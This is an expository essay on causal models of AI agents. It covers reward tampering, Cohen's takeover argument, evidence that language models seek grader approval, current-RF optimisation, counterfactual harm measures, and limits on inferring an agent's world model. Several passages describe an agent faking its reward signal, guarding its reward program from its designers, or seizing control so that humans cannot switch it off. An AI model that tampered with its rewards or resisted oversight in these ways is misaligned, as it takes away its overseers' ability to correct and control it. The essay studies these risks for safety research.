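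The two models have the causal graphs box→reward and box→camera→reward. Past data can't separate them if the camera has always copied the box exactly. If the camera had misread even one digit, and the agent had some other way of knowing what the box displayed, that record would favour the proximal model.

A capable agent need not wait for an accident. It can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3, the paper shows 1 and the reward is 1, then the distal model is false. Cohen thinks that a sufficiently advanced agent would run a test like this and then act on the result, given six assumptions:

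1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. With a wide enough range of actions, it is probably possible to take control of the reward and stop anybody from interfering.
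6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as humans, when winning is possible.

An agent that accepts the proximal model and plans far ahead would want permanent control over what the camera sees. According to Cohen, it would have to take over the world to get this, because people would switch the agent off if they noticed a smaller attempt.

The assumptions do not hold for every agent. A chess program can account for its rewards with a model in which the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The proximal model would have to represent the Earth and a computer that simulates chess games, and is so much more complicated that the program would never test it. An agent that plans only for its next few rewards might not gain enough from the test to justify running it. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption by planning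 for the worst case among many plausible models.

#### What the paper cannot test

To teach the agent that tampering doesn't count, designers could hold up pieces of paper themselves during training and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as wrong. But these data also fit a modified proximal model in which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen suggests that enough complications of this kind might make an agent ignore the proximal model from the start. That would change the agent's bias rather than give it evidence against the model.

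The paper test shows whether the signal follows the box or the camera, but not what the signal is for. Suppose two agents watch the test and both accept that the signal follows the camera. One thinks its goal is a good world, so the reward of 1 was a false message. The other thinks its goal is to receive high rewards, so the 1 was as good as any other. As in the example of the robot with its shower and its cakes, each explanation combines a true reward with a form of corruption (or none) that makes the signal equal 1.

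Cohen and colleagues raise this second question when they claim that an agent can never separate "the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". A spoken explanation would not help, because it would be another message.

By the same reasoning, no reward can show that an agent is wrong to want a good world, so the ambiguity alone doesn't imply that an agent will tamper. Cohen's prediction also requires that the agent try to maximise whatever arrives through its reward channel. Such an agent can learn all it needs to know from the paper test.

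### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects this premise for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent during training, but that the agent need not care about it. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever made it recognise and collect trash. The robot may then seek trash and have no interest in the reward number itself.

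Turner later restricted the claim to "model-free policy gradient algorithms", which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without learning a model of the environment. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion that quotes this restriction, one participant replies that the claim would not apply to humans, who plan with models at least some of the time, or to other capable agents. Another points out that model-free training can produce a network that models its environment and maximises reward. For example, a network could learn to estimate the probability that the rewarded option has changed, and to switch after enough failures.

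Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games and must discover what earns points. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, form hypotheses and test them. Cohen considers this equivalent to deliberately maximising reward. Hear This Idea's interviewers also bring up humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive success but who mostly don't pursue it for its own sake. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can train only on real events, while a learning algorithm can use a model to train an agent on imagined ones. People have not had time to evolve adaptations to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a good model could prepare an agent for them in advance.

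The video games show that some agents must learn from a reward signal while they act, but not that such an agent would fake the signal if it could. A player can use the score to find out what a game requires without wanting to fake a higher one. Training can separate this player from one that would fake the score only if it includes opportunities to do so, and the result also depends on which signal the training uses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI that wants a high reward number in its log files. If the AI edits the log without changing the reward used in training, training does not favour this behaviour. But if it passes its test cases, it raises both numbers, and training reinforces its motive even though that motive concerned only the log.

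Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Several similar goals are also plausible for the same reasons, so the argument does not single out the reward signal.

#### Recent evidence

Language models often exploit flaws in their tests, for instance by writing the expected answers into their code. In December 2025, Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argued that almost all such behaviour is specification gaming, in which an AI finds an unintended solution to the task as specified. Specification gaming isn't evidence of reward tampering, and a model might do it without caring about reward. Turner noted that there were no experimental data yet on forms of reward optimisation other than tampering.

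A 2026 post from OpenAI reports that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, reason explicitly about what the grader (the person or program that scores their answers) will reward, without special prompting. This suggests that they seek reward, but it is a poor measure of how much, since a model can act on beliefs about the grader without stating them. OpenAI's definition of a reward-seeker also covers models that seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

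*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for the tendency directly. A model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The experimenters therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader by training them on invented documents, some claiming that it rewarded completing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. A model that isn't pursuing the grader's approval should behave the same after training on either set.

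One model was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences at a later stage of reinforcement learning than at an earlier one. The average shift towards those preferences was 33% in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86% in a version of it deliberately trained to exploit its rewards.

This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to what earns reward, but weaker evidence for Cohen's prediction. A model that tries to please its grader has not necessarily tried to change the grader or the reward signal, and the experiment does not show whether it would if it could.

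### Judging the future by the present reward function

Designers may be able to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its rewards without determining what the agent has concluded about them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse a method that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, which they call *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function).

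The plant's agent gets its reward from a program on a computer. If the agent could edit the program so that it always returned one unit, the agent would collect the full reward without affecting the panel or the pressure. Let Sₜ be the state at step t and Θₜ the version of the program running then. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. A current-RF agent at step k instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it evaluates every future state with the program it has at step k. That program gives no extra reward for a future in which a different program gives higher rewards, so the agent gains nothing directly from the edit.

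The program may still matter to the agent indirectly, because the agent's later actions will follow whatever program is running then. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two versions of the agent. One takes into account that its program may change, so it has a reason to protect its present program, even from its designers. The other plans as if it would keep following its present program, so it has no reason to protect or change it.

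They illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the program when the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter the program directly.

- An ordinary agent makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
- The current-RF agent that protects its program avoids the user and collects rocks.
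- The other current-RF agent doesn't avoid the user or alter the program. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

These results depend on arrows that must be missing from the causal influence diagram:

- No arrow runs from the reward program to the state. If other people could read the program, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- No arrow runs from the intended reward function to the state. Otherwise the agent might alter its program because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.
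- No arrow runs from a later program to the rewards that the present program assigns. The present program must judge only the state, and not which program is running.

If all three are missing, the first kind of current-RF agent has no incentive concerning the program except to preserve it. The second kind has no incentive to influence the program if just the first and third are missing. The designers control the third because they write the program, but the other two depend partly on how people respond to it.

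The method also fixes the agent's goal in advance, so a mistaken program stays in use until somebody corrects it. An agent could instead try to learn the intended reward function from people's feedback. But it would need to know how that feedback relates to people's intentions, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that it can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended rewards. The designers have to specify the relationship, and a mistake in their specification could lead the agent to ignore valid corrections.

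#### Tampering with what the program reads

Current-RF optimisation does not stop the plant's agent from writing a 1 on a gauge. The current program gives reward whenever the panel shows a 1, so it would give that future a high score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat tampering with a reward function's inputs as a separate problem with separate remedies.

One solution is to let the reward program see the agent's past actions, so that it can withhold reward after the agent writes on the panel. But the designers would need to know that the number on the panel is a reading. If it were a set point, changing it would be part of the agent's job, and the program would be penalizing the agent for doing so.

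Another remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. At the plant, the program would set the reward according to how probable the agent considered high pressure. An agent that knew the number was a reading would gain nothing by writing a 1, because it would still put the probability of high pressure at 0.5. An agent that was sure the number was a set point would write a 1 and count each hour as worth 0.9, even if the number was in fact a reading. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs will track progress on a task only if some observations reveal that progress. Without a separate pressure gauge, nothing the agent saw would correct its mistake.

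## What experiments on actions leave undecided

An experiment with a separate pressure gauge would settle whether the number on the heating plant's panel is a set point or a reading. Some other disagreements between causal models would remain even after every possible experiment on an agent's actions.

Suppose an outcome Y depends on a fair coin C that nobody sees, and an agent chooses an action D, which is 0 or 1. In the first model, Y always equals C. In the second, Y equals C when D=0 and the opposite of C when D=1.

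| Coin | Y if D=0, both models | Y if D=1, first model | Y if D=1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 half the time in both models whatever the agent does, so a randomised trial of D would show no effect in either, however large the trial. Yet changing D has no effect on Y in the first model and flips Y in every case in the second. D does not control Y in the sense used so far, because it never changes the probabilities of Y. But in the second model it does control Y in each individual case, so an agent that could see the coin could make Y always 1 by choosing D=1 when the coin showed 0 and D=0 when it showed 1. Seeing the coin would not help in the first model.

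The second model violates faithfulness because D and Y are independent even though an arrow runs from D to Y. If the coin landed on 1 60% of the time, switching D from 0 to 1 would lower the chance that Y=1 from 0.6 to 0.4, and a trial would reveal the effect.

Assuming faithfulness would rule out this model, but it does not solve the general problem. In the plant's set-point graph, G→W→H, a disturbance flips the pressure (W) away from the number (G) in 10% of hours. Suppose instead that the pressure is stuck high in 10% of hours, stuck low in another 10%, and follows the number in the rest. It still matches the number 90% of the time, whichever number somebody sets. The two models share a graph, satisfy faithfulness and predict the same results for every experiment. But in the model with flips, there are 10% of hours in which a 1 on the panel makes the pressure lower than a 0 would have,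 which never happens in the other model.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Such disagreements are the normal case, according to the causal hierarchy theorem. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem in terms of Judea Pearl's levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the given model at the lower level also matches it at the higher. The models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one of them.

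"Almost always" therefore refers to the space of possible models, not to how often exceptions occur in the systems people build. The usual defence of faithfulness has the same limitation.

For every causal model, another fits the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. Experiments usually leave some counterfactuals undecided too, but there are exceptions. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a variable Y that always copies a fair coin X. Any model that matches the experimental results must also make Y copy X in every single case, because the experiments rule out cases in which it doesn't. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that experiments also settle the counterfactuals for any fully deterministic model. These exceptions could be common in software, which often copies values exactly.

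### How many cases an action harms

Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a medical version of the coin example, adapted from one by Pearl. In a trial, a treatment has no effect on the survival rate. A patient who took it has died. In one model that fits the trial, the patient would have died anyway, but in another the patient would certainly have survived without the treatment.

If harm means being worse off than under some default action, the trial does not show whether the treatment harmed this patient. It does limit how many patients the treatment could harm. Let p0 be the success rate under the default and p1 the rate under the action. Each case belongs to one of four groups, with shares a, h, b and n:

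| | Succeeds under the action | Fails under the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds under the default** | a | h (harmed) |
| **Fails under the default** | b (helped) | n |

A trial measures p0 = a + h and p1 = a + b, but not the four shares, because nobody observes the same case under both actions. The harmed cases all succeed under the default and fail under the action, so h can be at most p0 and at most 1 − p1. Also, h = p0 − a, and a can be at most p1, so h is at least p0 − p1. It cannot be negative either. Together:

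max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

The harm is lowest when a is as large as the two rates allow and highest when a is as small as they allow. For the coin, both rates are 0.5, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.5, and one model gives 0 while the other gives 0.5. At the plant, if a 0 on the panel is the default and high pressure counts as success, p0 is 0.1 and p1 is 0.9. The harm from setting a 1 therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, and again each model gives one of the bounds.

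The width of the interval is the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1. The interval is therefore widest for the coin, and it shrinks to a point when either rate is 0 or 1, as with exact copying.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses bounds of this kind, due to Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, to limit what an AI system could believe about the harm its decisions cause. The paper's theorem, as printed, has the action's success rate where its failure rate should be. If everybody succeeds with or without the action, the printed version implies that the action harms everybody.

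### Making an agent averse to harm

Two treatments can have the same success rate and harm different numbers of people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only treatment 2 harms anyone, because it kills some patients who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues put its harm at 0.1.

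A trial could not reveal this difference. For both treatments p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0.8, so the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Knowing that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients would not settle the amount of harm. The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that the treatment kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered without it. The harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who would have died untreated, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have recovered. For a patient who dies on either treatment, the trial results are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that the patient would have lived untreated.

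To make agents avoid harm, Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action as the average of max(0, U(default) − U(action)), where U(default) and U(action) are the utilities the same person would get under the default and the action. The expected benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default, so a trial measures this difference but not its two parts. A harm-averse agent maximises expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, with λ above zero.

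Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which penalises variance, never chooses the extra $10, and if it is sufficiently risk-averse it cancels the investment. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade that adds $10.

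The harm-averse assistant needs to know how the trade works, because the trade's results alone would not show that it was harmless. A different trade might turn each return of Y dollars into 210 − Y dollars. Its returns would also average $110 with a standard deviation of $100, but its expected harm would be about $75.

#### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it scores only the action, its outcome and the context, as all standard machine learning objectives do, including reward models trained on human feedback. They call an action "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise would lead it to favour a strictly harmful action, provided only that the user's utility depends on outcomes to some degree. An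 objective that always favours the default action is an exception, since the default does no harm by definition.

The coin shows why the theorem holds for other objectives. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments. In one environment, the first treatment leaves every outcome as it would have been and the second reverses it. In another environment, their roles are swapped. Outcomes have the same frequencies under both treatments in both environments, so a factual objective ranks the treatments the same way in each environment, and whichever treatment it ranks higher is needlessly harmful in one of them.

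Richens and colleagues also prove that their harm-averse objective does not favour needless harm in any environment. But the agent must calculate harm from the correct structural causal model, which experiments on its actions do not determine. An agent that believed the first coin model would calculate zero harm for D=1 even if the second were true. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is known, and describe upper bounds on the harm for when it is not.

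The same assumption affects their main application, to doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They use a model of how symptoms respond to the dose, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. They calculate that a lower dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm and lose only 2% of the effect. These figures depend on the assumption that each patient's random deviation from the predicted response is the same at every dose. If the deviation changed sign between no drug and the chosen dose, the model would predict the same trial results but more harm. De Lara's two models of Alice's response to a higher dose, described earlier, disagree in the same way.

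### Objections to this definition of harm

The definition follows philosophers' counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms somebody if they would have been better off without it. Critics object that this overlooks harms that something else would have caused anyway. If an agent cuts off the neighbour's heating just before a failing pump would have done so, the neighbour is hardly worse off, so on this account the agent has done almost no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that theories of causation face the same puzzles, and that a formal causal analysis resolves them. For complicated cases, they offer a measure of harm that depends on the path by which an action takes effect. This may give better answers, but it requires even more detailed knowledge of the causal model.

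Another difficulty is that measuring harm requires a default action for comparison. Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but given the trial results, its harm compared with treatment 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If the default is to do nothing, an agent that withholds a cure does no harm. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to suit the purpose, such as a placebo for judging a medicine and standard practice for judging negligence. This is sensible, but it makes the amount of harm partly a matter of convention.

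Whether agents should give harm extra weight is also debatable, and the theorems show only what harm aversion requires of an agent, not whether it is right. With λ=1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent would prefer a treatment that harmed nobody and had a recovery rate of 71%, even though nine more patients in every hundred would die. Before treatment, any patient who cared only about surviving would choose treatment 2.

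*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition that uses a default level of utility instead of comparing outcomes alone. Richens and colleagues say that, in simple cases, this definition counts an action as harmful if it leaves somebody below that level and a different action would have given them more utility. They object that the definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is impractical except in simple models.

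Under the rival definition, harm still differs between the two models of the coin. If utility equals Y and the default level is 1, the action D=1 is harmful in no cases in the first model and in half of all cases in the second. Bellot and colleagues describe another causal measure, the chance that an action would produce a bad outcome in cases that turned out well under the default. For D=1, this chance is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

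### When an incentive depends on counterfactuals

An instrumental control incentive on X is also a counterfactual concept, because it is defined by setting X to the value it would have had under another decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that it corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that passes through X.

Write X(d) for the value X would have under decision d, and U(d, x) for the utility when the decision is d and X is x. If the agent's best decision is d, the natural indirect effect of switching to d′ is:

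E[U(d, X(d′))] − E[U(d, X(d))]

The first term combines two decisions in a single case, so no trial of the decision observes it directly. Pearl's mediation formula calculates it from ordinary data:

E[U(d, X(d′))] = Σₓ E[U | D=d, X=x] × P(X=x | D=d′)

To calculate the indirect effect, we weight the average utility for each value of X under decision d by how often X has that value under d′, sum the results, and subtract E[U | D=d].

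Suppose the number on the plant's panel is a set point, and an agent that sets it gets one unit of utility when the flow to the neighbouring building is high. With a 1 on the panel, the probability of high flow is 0.82. If the pressure instead responded as it would to a 0, that probability would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 by the formula. The indirect effect through the pressure is therefore 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, which is the panel's whole effect on the flow.

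The formula is valid under these conditions:

- The decision shares no hidden common cause with X or with the utility. Choosing the decision at random guarantees this.
- X(d′) is independent of U(d, x). This normally requires that X and the utility share no common cause apart from the decision. If they share measured causes that the decision does not affect, one can apply the formula within groups of cases that have the same values of those causes, and then average the results.
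- Every value of X that occurs under d′ also occurs under d. Otherwise the data contain no utility to average for that value.

The disturbances in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams are independent, so a common cause of X and the utility must appear as a separate variable. Anyone who omits it may apply the formula where it does not hold. If the plant's number is a set point, and assuming faithfulness and no selection bias, the records already rule out a hidden common cause of pressure and flow.

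#### A hidden common cause of X and the utility

Randomising the decision does not remove a common cause of X and the utility. Suppose X matches D except when a hidden disturbance flips it, which happens 10% of the time. In one model, the utility copies X. In the other, the utility follows D directly, but the same disturbance flips it too. In both models, X always equals the utility, and both match D 90% of the time. The best decision is D=1, and according to the mediation formula, switching only X's response to D=0 would lower the expected utility from 0.9 to 0.1. This is correct in the first model, but in the second X has no effect on the utility, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

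Imperfect copying between D and X distinguished two similar models earlier, but it does not distinguish these two. Because of the hidden common cause, the utility is 0 in both models whenever D is 1 and X happens to be 0. Forcing X to 0 while D is 1 would distinguish them, because the utility would then be 0 in the first model and average 0.9 in the second.

In other cases, even experiments on both D and X are not enough to tell whether there is an incentive on X. Suppose D=0 makes X show one hidden coin and gives no utility, while D=1 sets X to 1 and gives one unit of utility if X matches a second hidden coin. The two coins are separate in one model but are the same coin in the other. In both models, the best decision is D=1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose X responded as it would to D=0 while everything else followed D=1, so that X showed the first coin. In the model with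 separate coins, X would match the second coin half the time, so the expected utility would still be 0.5 and there would be no incentive on X. In the model with a single coin, X would always match, which would raise the expected utility to 1 and create an incentive.

No experiment on D and X reveals which model is true. When D=0, there is no utility to observe, and when D=1, X no longer shows the first coin. An engineer could find out only by splitting the decision so that whatever sets X receives 0 and everything else receives 1. This may be easy in a program whose parts take separate inputs, but it is much harder for a recommender system, because the same posts both shape a user's opinions and attract the clicks.

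## Inferring which causal model an agent holds

Observers of an agent face a similar problem because its past choices may fit several internal causal models that imply different best actions in a new situation. If they can't tell which model the agent uses, they can't predict what it will do there, even if they know its goal and it always chooses the action it expects to be best.

Bellot and colleagues work out how much an agent's past behaviour limits its later behaviour. They use "internal model" to mean a structural causal model that accounts for the agent's choices, whatever mechanism actually produces them.

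### A medical AI with two possible models

In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and gets one unit of utility for each patient who recovers. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Types 1 and 4 normally have a blood pressure of 1, and the others have 0. The table gives two models' recovery functions by listing the types that recover.

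| Treatment | Blood pressure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 |

During training, patients have their normal blood pressure, so the rows for blood pressure 1 apply to types 1 and 4, and the rows for blood pressure 0 apply to types 2, 3 and 5. In both models, types 3 and 4 recover under treatment 0, and types 1, 2 and 4 recover under treatment 1. The success rates are therefore 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, so an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1.

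Now suppose the AI treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The rows for blood pressure 1 then apply to all five types. In the first model, treatment 0 cures one of the five types and treatment 1 cures four, so the success rates are 0.2 and 0.8. In the second model, the success rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The AI will choose treatment 1 if it holds the first model and treatment 0 if it holds the second, but we can't tell from its training record which it holds.

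### What observers can rule out

An AI is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for all observed variables there under every decision. An AI with either model is grounded in the training environment. It is reasonable to assume that an AI is grounded there if it has tried each treatment many times, but this assumption does not cover environments where something other than the treatment has changed.

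An AI is *weakly predictable* after such a change if observers can rule out at least one decision because no internal model that fits the data makes that decision the best one. It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all decisions but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two treatments.

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues covers changes that set some variables Z to known values z, when the AI sees a context c before deciding. Among training cases under decision d, let p(d) be the share with both context c and Z = z, m(d) the average utility in those cases, and r(d) the share in which Z has some other value. Utility lies between 0 and 1. A grounded AI is weakly predictable exactly when L(d) − H(d\*) > 0 for some pair of decisions d and d\*, where:

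- L(d) = m(d) × p(d) / (p(d) + r(d))
- H(d\*) = (m(d\*) × p(d\*) + r(d\*)) / (p(d\*) + r(d\*))

L(d) is the lowest expected utility that any fitting model allows for d after the change, and H(d\*) is the highest that any allows for d\*. Observers can rule out d\* when H(d\*) is less than L(d) for some alternative d. As with the natural bounds on the panel's effect, L assigns a utility of 0 to the cases in which Z had another value, and H assigns them 1.

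The medical AI sees no context, so both denominators equal 1. Among the 40% of patients who already have a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 cures everybody and treatment 0 cures half. After the change, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so observers can't rule out either treatment. The second model attains the −0.4 limit.

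No training results could have made this AI predictable, because 60% of patients normally have a blood pressure of 0. Among patients with a blood pressure of 1, the success rates are 0.5 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1. With these rates, observers could rule out treatment 0 only if those patients made up more than two thirds of the total. In both models, the patient's type is a hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery. If observers knew that the AI's model had no such common cause, they could also predict its choice. The success rates after the change would then be the same as those of patients who already have a blood pressure of 1, so the AI would choose treatment 1.

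#### More environments and vaguer changes

Training in more environments tightens the bounds. Theorem 2 covers an AI that is also grounded in environments where experimenters set some of the variables in Z. Its bounds are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit that any of these environments provides.

For example, suppose the new environment sets blood pressure and diet to fixed values, and only 20% of patients normally have both values. If treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.1 + 0.8) = −0.7. Now suppose the AI has also trained in a hospital that fixed only the diet, where 70% of patients had the required blood pressure and the treatments had the same success rates among them. The limit rises to 0.7 − (0.35 + 0.3) = 0.05, so observers can rule out treatment 0 even though nobody has tried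 fixing both variables at once.

According to Theorem 3, if the AI learns only that something has changed in how a variable arises, and not what, observers can't rule out any decision, whatever data they have from its training. The AI might expect a change that makes either treatment always succeed and the other always fail, so the lower limit on every advantage is −1. Information about the new setting can raise these limits. If observers and the AI both know that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, the lower limits for patients in that group are −0.55 for treatment 1 and still −1 for treatment 0.

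Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that observers know the AI's utility. Suppose the AI has its own idea of recovery, which includes at least 90% of the cases doctors count as recoveries. When the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, the limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If observers know nothing about how the two ideas are related, both limits are −1.

Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even if the environment never changes. A decision is unfair, by one definition, if the patient would have fared differently as a member of another group. The range of beliefs about this difference that fits an AI's behaviour always has width 1 and includes no difference, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

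### Agents that adapt to many changes

Other results by some of the same researchers seem to point the other way. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which adapts well to enough changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, and that observers can reconstruct this model from its decisions. They assume that:

- The agent makes one decision, which affects its utility but nothing else that the utility depends on. Predicting a label is an example.
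- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent does well after every *local intervention* on any variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that uses only its own value, such as fixing or reversing it.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

The observers must also know the utility function. For almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions then determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility, including variables that the agent never sees. The exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average, because it never affects which decision is best.

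The proof finds the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision switches. In the medical example, suppose a hospital fixes blood pressure at 1 for a randomly chosen share q of patients, and the AI knows q but not which patients are affected. In the first model, the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q, which is always positive. In the second model, it is 0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q, which becomes negative once q exceeds 1/3. If the AI switches treatments at q = 1/3, observers who know the ordinary advantage of 0.2 can work out that the AI expects an advantage of −0.4 when every patient's blood pressure is fixed at 1.

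If an agent makes mistakes but its expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low after any of these changes.

They compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment with side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, and so has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

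The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the direction of an arrow, no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts to every change. An agent trained only on the heating plant's records might still hold the right graph, but only by luck or because its designers built in the arrow's direction.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action) never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds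 at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Suppose an action leads to high pressure 90% of the time. If the agent has no failures beyond the unavoidable ones (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.06 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 201 steps. Even at δ = 0.75, the error is at most 0.12 for goals of 51 steps.

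Observers recover the probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. In one version, the agent's first action must commit it to one of two outcomes, either that a transition succeeds at most k times or that it succeeds more often, and the agent then tries the transition repeatedly. With ten attempts and a success rate of 0.9, the best agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 8 and "at most k" from 9 onwards, and this switch at 9 out of 10 reveals the probability.

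In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of this procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is more likely to work. Choosing a 1 over a 0 on the plant's panel is right whether the chances of high pressure are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5.

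A single task reveals only part of a model too. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities and learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For three states and two actions that is 3 bits, while a full description would need 12 separate probabilities.

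### Why the results are compatible

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, observers know what the agent does after every intervention, including those whose results Bellot and colleagues are trying to predict. If observers had already seen the medical AI treat patients with a fixed blood pressure, they would not need bounds on its choice. The theorem also assumes that the agent does well after each intervention in the real world, so its model must be correct. Bellot and colleagues assume only that the model is correct in training, so it could be wrong about the drug.

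The result on goals requires no new environments but recovers less. Transition probabilities don't show how variables within the same state affect each other. Richens and colleagues point out that almost all sets of transition probabilities fit both X→Y and X←Y, and they conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If the medical AI were perfect at every goal concerning blood pressure and recovery, observers could recover the exact probability of each combination under each treatment. They would still not know which treatment it would choose once a drug fixed the blood pressure, because both models give those probabilities.

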